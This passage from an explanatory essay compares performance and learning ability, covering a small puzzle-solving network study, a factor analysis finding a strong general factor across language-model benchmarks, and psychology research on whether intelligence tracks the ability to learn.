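| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Pairs of rules never used together in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had all appeared together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never appeared together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

In familiar worlds, the version with descriptions did slightly better than the one with examples, so the two would score about equally on a performance test there. But on the least familiar rules, the version with descriptions solved only about half as many puzzles as the one with examples, and fewer than the version given no information about the rules.

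Gangloff and Hůla think the network relied too heavily on the description. A network that always receives the correct rules never has to infer them from the grid, so it has no other way to work them out when it misreads an unfamiliar description. To test this, they withheld the description from half of the training puzzles. Success on the least familiar rules rose from 34.6 to 58.8 per cent, while success on new combinations of familiar rules fell only from 98.3 to 96.5.

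This is the clearest example here of performance and adaptability differing, because the networks were nearly identical and had trained on the same puzzles. But the study was small, with rules from only one family and a single network design of about a million parameters. Gangloff and Hůla did not test language models, which might infer the rules in other ways.

### One general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between people's scores. Psychologists call this number *g*, for general intelligence, and it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores across a set of tests.

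In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Many scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those scores.

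Part of this is due to when the models were released, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66 per cent. By this measure, the general factor is stronger in language models than in people.

Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened as companies have specialised their models. Among models released within a few months of each other, its share fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 77 per cent in mid-2024. Each figure is based on only seven models. For the later period, he had only four models with the necessary scores, too few for a proper statistical test.

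He also infers trade-offs between abilities from the correlations that remain between benchmarks after he removes the general factor. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, but this average is weak evidence of trade-offs. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if no ability comes at the expense of another. The correlations between particular pairs may be more informative. For example, advanced mathematics and advanced science are still positively correlated after the subtraction.

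The main limitation of this evidence on performance and learning is that all five core benchmarks measure what a model can already do, not how much it improves with experience. Ilić and Gignac concluded that such scores reflect "achievement" more than intelligence. A strong general factor among the scores shows that models' skills rise together, possibly because the models were all trained on ever more text. Finding out whether the ability to learn rises with these skills would require including tests of learning in the analysis.

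### Practice and intelligence in people

In 1921, the psychologist Woodrow defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity. Twenty-five years later, his paper *The Ability to Learn* reviewed experiments in which people practised tasks such as adding numbers or solving anagrams over a long period. Their improvement had little to do with their intelligence scores, although people with high scores should have improved most if intelligence were the ability to learn. People who improved a lot at one task also didn't reliably improve a lot at others. Woodrow concluded that intelligence could not be the same as the ability to learn, at least as measured by practice gains.

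Gains are a poor measure of learning, so the result is weaker evidence against his earlier definition than it seems. Someone who starts near the top has little room to improve, however quickly they learned before the experiment. Wang's slope has the same problem.

Gains are also less reliable than the scores they come from, because errors in both the first and the last score affect them. If the spread of scores stays the same, the reliability of the gain is

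$$\frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of each test, meaning how closely repeated measurements would agree, and $c$ is the correlation between the first and last scores. With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, the gain has a reliability of only 0.5. Even if true improvement had a correlation of 0.4 with intelligence, the measured correlation would be at most about 0.28.

Later researchers measured learning more directly, by giving people material that was new to everyone. In one task, a person sees a word and presses one of several keys, and another word appears that depends on both the first word and the key. The person has to learn the result of every combination. Williams and Pearlberg (2006) found that people who learned these combinations better also tended to score higher on Raven's matrices, the test with incomplete patterns.

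In *Associative Learning Predicts Intelligence Above and Beyond Working Memory and Processing Speed*, Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) examined whether the link between learning ability and general intelligence only reflected other abilities. They gave 169 adolescents two learning tasks and tests of general intelligence, working memory (how much they could hold in mind at once) and processing speed (how fast they processed simple information). Learning ability helped predict general intelligence even after the researchers accounted for working memory and processing speed.

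These studies make it unlikely that learning and intelligence are unrelated, contrary to what Woodrow's results had suggested. They don't show that learning ability causes high intelligence scores, since reasoning well may also help people learn the combinations. Working memory and processing speed also contributed independently, so people's intelligence scores reflect more than how well they learn.

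The link between learning and intelligence in people doesn't necessarily hold for machines. An engineer can copy all a trained network's skills into another machine in minutes, then stop the copy from learning anything else.
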